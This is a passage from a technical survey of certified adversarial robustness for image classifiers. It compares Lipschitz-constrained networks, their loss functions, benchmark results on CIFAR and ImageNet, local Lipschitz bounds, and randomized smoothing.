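Béthune and colleagues trained small 1-Lipschitz networks, with about 400,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 and varied only the loss settings. Settings that gave higher clean accuracy also led to lower robust accuracy, with cross-entropy and with two other losses. The 88.2% validation accuracy mentioned earlier came from tuning the loss in this way, without residual connections or other common aids to training.

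*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a similar range with a larger network, trained with cross-entropy at different fixed Lipschitz constants. Multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by L has the same effect on the loss as a temperature of L, so the constant acts as the temperature here.

| Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
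|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Raising the setting from its default of 1 to 4 improves all three measures, so a network trained at the default loses accuracy without gaining robustness. Above 4, higher accuracy comes with lower robustness. When this network's clean accuracy is close to the 88.2% that Béthune and colleagues report, it has almost no certified accuracy.

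Robustness probably falls less than certified accuracy does. At a constant of 128, AutoAttack failed on 32.8% of the test images, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary network. The attack radius was 0.5, more than three times the radius used for the certificates.

### Losses with a target radius

A loss can stop rewarding margin once an input has enough of it. The *hinge loss* for a single score is

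max(0, m − y · f(x)),

where m is the target score. With a 1-Lipschitz score, it reaches zero when the prediction is correct and certified at radius m. For several classes, Brau and colleagues give the version

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M),

where M is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival and ε is the target radius. An input that reaches the target no longer influences training.

The hinge loss gives no reason to go beyond the target, even where extra margin would cost nothing. Mathieu Serrurier and colleagues therefore combined it with the mean-certificate objective in 2021:

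−y · f(x) + α · max(0, m − y · f(x)).

The loss depends only on the mean certificate when α = 0 and behaves like the hinge loss when α is very large. Béthune and colleagues traced their curve using this loss, the hinge loss and cross-entropy.

Another option keeps cross-entropy but makes the task harder during training. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, combined an offset with a temperature. In the notation used here, their loss is

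−(1/τ) · log p, where p is the correct class's entry in softmax(τ · (F(x) − m · e)).

The vector e has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so the loss subtracts the offset m from the correct class's score. With m = √2 · L · ε, the loss treats a correct prediction whose certified radius is exactly ε as a tie. Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained the same effect in 2018 by raising all the other scores. According to Brau and colleagues, lowering the temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but reduces clean accuracy more.

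The reward for large scores also helps push the layers of a constrained network towards orthogonality, without an explicit requirement. Prach and Lampert observe that their rescaled layers can produce a wider range of outputs if their columns are orthogonal, and a wider range allows a lower loss.

### Losses for networks with a variable constant

Training can also change the constant together with the margins. In the globally robust networks of Leino and colleagues, known as GloRo Nets, no layer has a fixed limit. Instead, the extra "not certified" output gets the score

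max over i ≠ j of (Fᵢ(x) + ε · Kᵢⱼ),

where j is the predicted class and Kᵢⱼ is an upper bound on how fast class i can gain on class j as the input changes. This is the highest level that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class within a distance of ε. The prediction has a certificate if its own score is at least as high.

Suppose every K is √2 and the scores are again 3.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "ship". At a radius of 36/255, the extra output is 2.6 + 0.2 = 2.8. This is lower than the score for "cat", so the network certifies its answer. At a radius of 0.5, the extra output is 2.6 + 0.71 = 3.31. This is higher than the score for "cat", so the network does not certify its answer.

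Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs, including the extra one, which is never the correct answer. An input therefore adds to the loss if its prediction is wrong or lacks a certificate. Since K is computed from the network's weights, training can reduce the loss by enlarging the margin or by shrinking K. Leino and colleagues got better results with a two-term loss. The first term is the cross-entropy of the original scores. The second penalises the difference between the probabilities with and without the extra output, and the weight given to this term sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

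Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, put the certified radius itself into the loss, because a large margin alone does not guarantee a large radius. Their extra term depends on

min over i ≠ y of (F_y(x) − Fᵢ(x)) / K_iy,

which is a certified radius for a correctly classified input. The term penalises small radii and applies only to correct predictions. To let every rival class contribute to the gradient, Fazlyab and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth approximation that never exceeds it, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

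GloRo's extra output depends only on the strongest rival class at any one time. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, found that this becomes inefficient with many classes, because lowering one rival's score can let another take its place. During the first 100 passes through the data, the strongest rival changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% on CIFAR-10.

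Their alternative, EMMA, gives every rival class its own offset. For class i, it first computes the radius at which the correct class y is currently safe from that rival:

κᵢ = (F_y(x) − Fᵢ(x)) / K_iy.

It then clips each value to between 0 and the target ε, multiplies it by K_iy, and adds the result to the rival's score before computing cross-entropy. A rival that is ahead of the correct class gets no offset, so training first pushes toward a correct prediction. If a rival is behind, but not by enough for a certificate, the offset raises its score to an exact tie with the correct class. Once the target is met, the offset stops growing.

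In the cat example with ε = 0.5, the prediction is safe against "dog" only to a radius of 0.35, so EMMA raises the score for "dog" from 2.6 to 3.1. The prediction is safe against "ship" well beyond 0.5, and the score for "ship" rises from 0.4 to 1.1. Training treats these offsets as constants. Otherwise the adjusted score for "dog" would always equal the score for "cat", and the original score for "dog" would cancel out.

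Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with the two-term GloRo loss at a radius of 36/255. In their residual network, EMMA raised certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. The gain grew with the number of classes, which fits their explanation. In a plain convolutional network, the gains were 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8, so they did not grow steadily with the number of classes.

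### Taking influence away from secure inputs

Some earlier 1-Lipschitz networks used cross-entropy with a reward for margin:

cross-entropy − γ · max(M, 0).

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, criticise this reward because it switches on abruptly when a prediction becomes correct and then stays equally strong however large the margin is. The influence of cross-entropy fades as the margin grows while the reward's does not, so inputs that already have large margins can dominate training.

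They support the criticism with a theorem showing that, for a family of functions with limited capacity, the average margin loss on the training data cannot be much lower than the error rate on new data. They conclude that margins cannot grow indefinitely, because a small Lipschitz constant limits capacity. But the theorem gives no useful limit if the error rate on new data is small. A more direct reason is the distance between differently labelled inputs, which limits the margins of a 1-Lipschitz function even if the function classifies every input correctly.

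For their network, BRONet, they designed an *annealing loss* that reduces the influence of secure inputs. With p again the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature, it is

−(1/τ) · (1 − p)^β · log p.

Under cross-entropy, an input with p = 0.5 adds about seven times as much to the loss as one with p = 0.9. With the annealing factor at the paper's standard setting of β = 5, it adds about 20,000 times as much.

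Lai and colleagues compared the distribution of certified radii on CIFAR-100 under three losses:

| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| Cross-entropy with margin reward | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Annealing loss | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

The margin reward raised the median by 7% and the variance by 37%, and the larger skewness indicates a longer tail of very secure inputs. The annealing loss raised the median by 10% and the variance by only 9%, as expected if it moved margin from very secure inputs to typical ones.

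Moving margin can also lower certified accuracy at large radii. On CIFAR-10, the annealing loss raised a medium-sized BRONet's clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.8 points, but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.0 points. On ImageNet, where most images are harder to certify, adding the loss to an earlier network raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points and certified accuracy by 1.3 points at 36/255 and 1.8 points at 108/255.

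### Choosing the constant by calibration

With these losses, someone has to choose a temperature or a Lipschitz constant, usually by trying several values. Chiron and colleagues propose using *calibration* instead. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

A constant that is too low makes a network underconfident, for the same reason that the probability stopped at 0.91 in the earlier example. In the experiments with fixed constants, the network with L = 1 had an accuracy of 63% but an average confidence of only about 40%. With L = 128, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Average confidence should match accuracy at some constant between these two.

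The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which multiplies all the scores of a trained network by one number. As with any rescaling after training, this leaves the certified radii unchanged. *LiST*, short for Lipschitz Scaling Training, makes the correction during training, where it also affects what the network learns. After each pass through the data, it finds the multiplier s that best calibrates the network on held-out images, and then updates the constant:

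new L = s · L.

Training raises the constant when the network is underconfident (s above 1) and lowers it when the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, runs that started with constants from 0.01 to 10 all ended near 34.7, within 3% of each other. Training at L = 1 and correcting afterwards would not have found this value. The best multiplier for that network was only about 1.85, because a network trained under a tighter limit learns different features and is less accurate.

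The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.8 percentage points with LiST, compared with 4.7 for an ordinary network and 1.6 for the best fixed constant. Clean accuracy was 86.6%. Chiron and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 34.5% at a radius of 36/255 in their main comparison, but only about 26% in a later one with the same constant, so it is unclear how robust this setting is.

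Even the higher figure is far below the 62.1% that the network with L = 4 reaches. A calibrated network's probabilities match how often it is right, but Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion need not maximise certified robustness. The calibrated constant also depends on the amount of training data, and it fell to 5.2 when they trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They have not proved that each training setup has only one such value.

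Adding an offset of 3 to the loss raises LiST's certified accuracy to 63.1% and lowers its clean accuracy to 76.9%. The network with a fixed Lipschitz constant of L = 4 makes nearly the same trade-off, with 62.1% certified accuracy and 78.2% clean accuracy, but the average gap between its confidence and accuracy is 13.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for LiST.

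## How much accuracy do networks with certified smoothness give up?

Networks with a Lipschitz certificate are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the best of them now matches a small ordinary network. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the best one is 27 percentage points less accurate than a good ordinary network.

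Two other gaps are easy to confuse with this loss of accuracy. A network's certified accuracy is lower than its accuracy under attack, partly because the proof is conservative. Lipschitz certificates also cover fewer images at the same radius than randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over many noisy copies of it.

### The best results in late 2026

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, has the best overall results among classifiers with deterministic Lipschitz certificates. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes no later design. The table lists LipNeXt's best results on four image collections, with all radii measured in L2 distance. The generated images are extra training images made by a diffusion model.

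| Test images | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | No | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | No | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
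| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet, LipNeXt's lead over earlier designs depends on the radius. At radius 1, the earlier network LiResNet reached only 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy. At radius 36/255, Lai and colleagues' BRONet reached 40.7% certified accuracy with 86 million parameters and generated images. LipNeXt reached 41.2% with about 23 times as many parameters but no generated images.

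Hu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 400 of the ImageNet classes and measured their certified accuracy at radius 1. In networks with 32 layers, widening the layers to go from about 64 million parameters to a billion raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less, and certified accuracy stayed at about 27% when they went from 64 to 128 layers.

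With all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. If each further doubling added 1.3 points at radius 1, gaining ten more points there would require a network roughly 200 times as large.

### What has changed since 2024

Published results used to be hard to compare because each design used a different network size and training time. In 2024, Prach and colleagues tested seven designs with the same network structure, loss and optimizer. They fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU and used four network sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For each combination of design, size and image dataset, they tried 16 random training settings and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy on validation images.

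After 24 hours of training on CIFAR-10, SOC had the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 (66.3%) and a clean accuracy of 76.9%. Certified accuracy was 65.2% for convex potential layers, 64.6% for a Fourier-based design called LOT, and between 61% and 63% for the other four designs. LOT came first on Tiny-ImageNet, and convex potential layers came first on Imagenette, which has larger photographs. Prach and colleagues recommended convex potential layers for most purposes, SOC for users with plenty of computing time, and almost-orthogonal layers or BCOP where predictions must be fast.

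Medium-sized networks usually beat the largest ones, since a larger network makes fewer passes through the data within the 24-hour limit. The comparison therefore measures what a design achieves in a short training time, not the best it can do. Lai and colleagues also question whether SOC and LOT always stay within the Lipschitz limit, because SOC cuts an infinite series short and LOT relies on an iterative calculation that can fail to produce an orthogonal matrix, even with 64-bit numbers.

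Later designs avoid much of this computation. BRONet builds its orthogonal layers without iteration but still uses Fourier transforms. LipNeXt uses neither iteration nor Fourier transforms, and it trains with 16-bit numbers, which modern processors handle quickly. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

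The choice of layer now seems to matter less than the training data. Hu and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results for seven ways of limiting the layers, all in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranges only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Layers based on the Cayley transform, which did poorly in the 2024 comparison, reach 77.7%. Adding generated images alone raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 70.6% to 78.3%.

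### A larger radius costs clean accuracy

The two ImageNet rows in the table of LipNeXt results come from the same design, trained twice. Each time, Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Training for a test radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. Even so, only 55% of that network's correct predictions were certified at radius 1, compared with 72% at 36/255 for the other network.

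On CIFAR-10, the same trade-off appears between designs. These networks all trained without generated images:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-orthogonal layers (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
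| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

At a radius of 108/255, the oldest design in the table beats the larger LipNeXt by 5.7 points of certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower. SLL, which combines convex potential layers with the rescaling from almost-orthogonal layers, also beats both LipNeXt networks at this radius. The ranking at one radius is therefore a poor predictor of the ranking at another.

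The two LipNeXt rows differ in the same way, with the larger network more accurate on clean images and at 36/255 but less accurate at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues found that making the network even larger raised clean accuracy and lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small data set. But when they added generated images to the training data, the network with 512 million parameters beat the one with 256 million at every radius.

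### The gap to ordinary networks

The loss in clean accuracy is easiest to see when the networks have similar designs. Chiron and colleagues also trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with roughly the same design as their Lipschitz-constrained networks. It reached 93.0%, 14.8 points more than the constrained network with a Lipschitz constant of 4. Raising the constant to 128 narrowed the gap to 4.4 points but left almost no certificates.

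LipNeXt's 92.7% accuracy nearly matches that of the ordinary ResNet-18, and LipNeXt also certifies 81.7% of the test images. But the ResNet-18 has only about 11 million parameters and was trained without generated images. A network can now have both a guarantee and high accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it has to be much larger and train on more data than an ordinary one.

The strongest ordinary networks are much more accurate than those with certified smoothness. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues' Vision Transformer reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on CIFAR-100 and 88.6% on ImageNet, after pretraining on about 300 million other images. Pretraining explains only part of the lead. ConvNeXt, Zhuang Liu and colleagues' 2022 network, reached 84.3% when trained on ImageNet alone, with about 200 million parameters. LipNeXt has ten times as many parameters and is 27 points less accurate. The Lipschitz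 limit doesn't explain that whole gap, because LipNeXt also lacks learned convolutions and uses a different training procedure.

Encouraging smoothness may not reduce accuracy on easy images. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, the Lipschitz penalty at its standard strength raised clean accuracy on MNIST by 0.12 points and lowered it on CIFAR-10 by 2.66. But these networks have no certificates, so these small changes don't show how much accuracy is lost when smoothness is guaranteed.

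### The gap between proof and attack

The gap between a network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack is not a loss of accuracy. In the networks of Araujo and colleagues, this gap widened as the radius grew. Hu and colleagues report only clean and certified accuracy for LipNeXt, so its true robust accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet could be well above the certified 22.4%.

In Chiron and colleagues' figures, a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples had 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5. It was about 9 points more accurate on clean images and 10 points more accurate under the same attack than the network with a Lipschitz constant of 4, but it had no guarantee against other attacks.

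Certified accuracy is a guaranteed lower limit only if the computer's arithmetic is exact. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a formally verified certifier issued false certificates because of rounding in the network, even though the certifier itself computes exactly. Someone who controls the weights can exploit the rounding to produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray corrects for rounding by separately calculating how far it could move the scores.

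Deliberately chosen weights are a special case, and the finding does not show that LipNeXt's published figures are wrong. But LipNeXt uses 16-bit numbers, so the same correction would be worth applying to it.

### Why L2 and L∞ results do not compare

Brau and colleagues report that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without a certificate is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. This figure is not directly comparable with LipNeXt's certified 81.7%, because the two tests allow different changes to the images.

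The 74% is for attacks that can change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, an L∞ radius of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an L2 distance of 1.74, about 12 times LipNeXt's radius of 36/255. But the L2 test allows a change of 36 steps in a single value, which the L∞ test doesn't allow. Because each test allows changes that the other doesn't, neither percentage bounds the other.

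Converting a guarantee from one norm to another makes it much weaker, but the result can still be competitive where direct methods are weak. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites earlier work that obtained state-of-the-art L∞ certificates by converting the L2 guarantees of randomized smoothing.

Even two L2 radii can be hard to compare if the images differ in size. A radius of 36/255 allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by two thirds of a step, but allows only about a tenth of a step in an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. On ImageNet, a change of two thirds of a step requires a radius of 1. If the change per colour value is what matters, the ImageNet result comparable to the CIFAR-10 results at 36/255 is the 22.4% at radius 1, not the 41.2% at 36/255.

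### The gap to randomized smoothing

At the same L2 radius, randomized smoothing certifies more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who developed the standard method in 2019, certified 37% of test images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying, and certified 54% with a clean accuracy of 77%. LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network, certifies 22.4% at this radius, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%.

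*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 as 39.1% for ARS, an adaptive form of smoothing, and 41.1% for HyCAS, the paper's own hybrid of noise and Lipschitz layers. The table needs some caution, because it gives at most 36.8% at radius 0.5 for the 2019 method, where Cohen and colleagues reported 49%. The Lipschitz proof for HyCAS is also doubtful. It gives a stack of blocks the same bound of 2 as a single block, although two blocks in a row could stretch a change by a factor of 4.

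The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. Dhar and colleagues list 67.3% for ARS at radius 0.25. Trained with generated images, the largest LipNeXt certifies 68.6% at 72/255, or about 0.28, so it certifies at least as many at the smaller radius of 0.25. Carlini and colleagues certify more, about 79% at 0.25, but their method relies on pretrained models.

Smoothing needs far more computation per prediction to reach its higher figures. According to Prach and colleagues, classifying a single input can take up to 100,000 evaluations of the network, while a Lipschitz network needs one. Hu and colleagues say that most studies of smoothing therefore test at most 1,000 images, and that each certificate has a small chance of being false, typically kept below 0.1%. The higher figures don't apply when someone needs an answer in a fraction of a second or a guarantee with no chance of error.

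### Labelling every pixel

The difference in speed matters even more in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* tests a Lipschitz network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, using images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

The certificate covers the whole image at once, so a single limit applies to the total size of an attack's perturbation across all pixels. If two pixels have certified radii of 0.03 and 0.04, changing both labels takes a perturbation of at least √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The method sorts the correctly labelled pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, until the next one would push the sum above the square of the limit. No attack within the limit can change more of the correct labels than the number of pixels counted.

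The table compares this certificate with SegCertify, a smoothing method run on an ordinary network of the same type. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels guaranteed to keep their correct label.

| Radius | Method | Evaluations per image | Time per image | Certified pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 60 | 60 seconds | 53.5% |
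| 0.1 | Smoothing | 80 | 62 seconds | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 60 | 60 seconds | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 63 seconds | 84.8% |

Randomized smoothing overtakes the Lipschitz network but takes about 600 times as long. Its advantage seems to come from the more accurate network it is applied to, not from a tighter proof. When both methods certified the same Lipschitz network on photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to do better than the Lipschitz bound.

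The loss of clean accuracy depends on the measure. A Lipschitz network trained for accuracy labelled 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary network of the same design. But roads and buildings fill most of a street scene, so a network can label most pixels correctly while missing small objects. A stricter measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes. On this measure, the Lipschitz network scored 51.8% and the ordinary one 64.6%. This Lipschitz network was too fragile to give useful certificates, so the certified results come from one trained to favour robustness more.

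Guarantees are also much weaker for small objects. For the class "person" on Cityscapes, the overlap score was 47.4% on clean images, but the guaranteed score fell to 11.4% at radius 0.05 and to 3.8% at radius 0.1. In images this large, a radius of 0.1 is only enough to change every colour value by about a seventieth of a step. In a medical test on polyp images, the certificate at the same radius guaranteed only that the network would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

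## Can smoothness be had without a limit on every layer?

Researchers can control how fast a prediction can change without limiting every layer. They can bound the slope only near the input in question, or replace the network's answer with a vote among its answers on many noisy copies of the input. They can also train the network to be smooth near the data, without proving that it is.

### A bound near one input

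Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantee of this kind. Let y be the predicted class for an input x, and let Kⱼ(R) be the steepest slope of the difference F_y − Fⱼ anywhere within a distance R of x. The prediction cannot change within

min( R, the smallest value of (F_y(x) − Fⱼ(x)) / Kⱼ(R) over all other classes j ).

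As with Petersen and Zech's rule, one can choose the R that gives the largest radius. The proof follows the straight line from x to the altered input, along which y's lead over j shrinks by at most Kⱼ(R) times the distance covered. Using the slope of the difference between the two scores helps because any change that all the scores share cancels out.

Suppose a two-class score is tanh(100x), which jumps from almost −1 to almost 1 around x = 0. At x = 0.1, the score is practically 1 and the boundary is 0.1 away. The steepest slope anywhere is 100, so dividing the score by this global constant certifies a radius of only 0.01. Within 0.08 of the input, however, the steepest slope is about 7. The score divided by that slope is 0.14, so the whole 0.08 is certified. Widening the region to 0.09 includes slopes of up to 42, and the quotient drops to 0.024. The best choice of the region's radius,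 R, certifies about 0.083.

Hein and Andriushchenko expected a good classifier to be steeper in some places than in others. Leino and colleagues' theorem shows that it need not be, but ordinary training produces such uneven slopes, and a local bound can exploit them.

Kⱼ(R) is hard to find for a real network. With one hidden layer, the input to a neuron can change by at most R times the length of its weight vector, which limits how steep the neuron can become nearby. Deeper networks need far more computation, because the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately. In networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the local guarantee was larger than the global one in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, the global guarantee averaged between 13% and 24% of the local one, depending on the training method.

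### Dropping neurons that cannot switch on

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, found a local bound that takes less compute and works in deeper networks. For each input, they compute the range of values that each neuron can receive within the test radius. If a ReLU neuron's range lies entirely below zero, its output stays at zero throughout the region, so it cannot pass on any change. They delete that neuron's row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting rows or columns never raises a spectral norm, so the result is at most the layerwise product bound.

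Suppose a network computes ReLU(3x₁ − 2) + ReLU(x₂). Its matrices have norms 3 and √2, so the product bound is 4.24. Within a test radius of 0.14 around the input (0.5, 0.5), x₁ is at most 0.64. The first neuron then receives at most 3 × 0.64 − 2 = −0.08 and stays off. Without that neuron, both matrices have norm 1, so the product bound within this radius is 1.

Huang and colleagues use this bound during training, so the network can learn to keep neurons constant. They also cap each ReLU at a trainable upper limit, which makes the neuron constant above the limit as well as below zero. Another loss term encourages neurons to stay constant. They could then remove more than 45% of the rows and columns.

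The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, for networks with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. BCP is an earlier training method that relies on a global Lipschitz bound.

| Activation | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| ReLU | BCP with the local bound | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| MaxMin | GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% |
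| MaxMin | Cayley layers | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| MaxMin | BCP with the local bound | 77.4% | 60.7% |

Most of the gain comes from training with the bound. When Huang and colleagues applied the bound to an already trained BCP network, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%.

The local bound requires a separate norm calculation for every image and layer. A global method can reuse the vector from the last power iteration, because the matrices barely change between training steps. Here the reduced matrices differ from image to image, so Huang and colleagues store a starting vector for each image and layer. When they started from random vectors and ran only two rounds, certified accuracy fell to 0.5%. Ten rounds restored it to 51.6%. At test time, one layer needed 137 rounds on average. They only had to run the calculation on 13.8% of the test set, because the global bound had already certified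 some of the other images and an attack had already succeeded on the rest.

Later networks such as LipNeXt reached higher certified accuracy without local bounds. Their orthogonal layers also leave local bounds little to improve. For example, a 100 by 100 orthogonal matrix still has a spectral norm of exactly 1 after 45 rows and 45 columns are deleted. The remaining columns span 55 dimensions of the output space, and the remaining rows keep 55 of its 100 dimensions. These two subspaces must share a direction, and the reduced matrix preserves the length of any input it maps to that direction.

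Recent work has also tried local estimates on pretrained networks, where a true bound takes too much computation. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses them to detect attacks. A small change that flips a prediction leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where the margin is small, so the detector rejects images with small margins. With a valid global bound, it provably rejects every successful attack within the chosen radius. A local estimate can be too low, and then the proof doesn't hold for that image. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack tested within the radius, but the rejection was proven for only 62% to 82% of those attacks. At a radius of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of the clean images.

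### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around an unchanged network. The new classifier predicts the class that the network chooses most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation s is added to every number in the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible robustness guarantee for this classifier in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

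Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that the network assigns to a given class, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s. The network's predicted class can change abruptly, but p changes gradually, because moving x a little barely changes the distribution of noisy copies. To state this exactly, let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s for any network.

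Hadi Salman and colleagues give a short proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019):

- When x moves in some direction, p changes at a rate of 1/s times the average of z over all copies, where z is the copy's noise in that direction divided by s, and copies outside the class count as zero.
- For a fixed share p, this average is largest if the class takes exactly the copies with the largest z, which means that its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement.
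- The rate is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/s, where φ is the height of the normal bell curve.
- The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the product of the two slopes is 1/s.

The reason for the change of scale is also clear when the boundary is flat. If x lies at a distance d from the boundary, on the side of the class, the share p is Φ(d/s), so s · Φ⁻¹(p) equals d. The rescaled score is therefore the signed distance to the boundary. For other boundaries it is still 1-Lipschitz, without any limit on the layers.

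The radius follows as it did for ordinary scores. Let p_A be the share of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. A change of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/s and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/s. The winner therefore stays ahead within

certified radius = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With s = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Without the change of scale, the calculation would have to use the steepest possible slope of p itself, about 0.4/s, and would certify only 0.50 for the same shares. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone are not enough to certify any change larger than their formula gives, because for any such change, some network has the same shares at x and a different winner at the altered input.

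### What the vote costs

Nobody can compute a large network's vote shares exactly, so the certificate is based on a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its share that holds with 99.9% confidence. They assign the rest of the vote to a single rival. If the lower bound is not above one half, the method abstains. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies choose the winner, its share is at least 0.89 with the same confidence, and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.61.

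At this confidence level, a test of 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates, a rate that Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical. Sampling also limits the certified radius. With 10,000 copies, it is at most 3.2 times s, even when the vote is unanimous.

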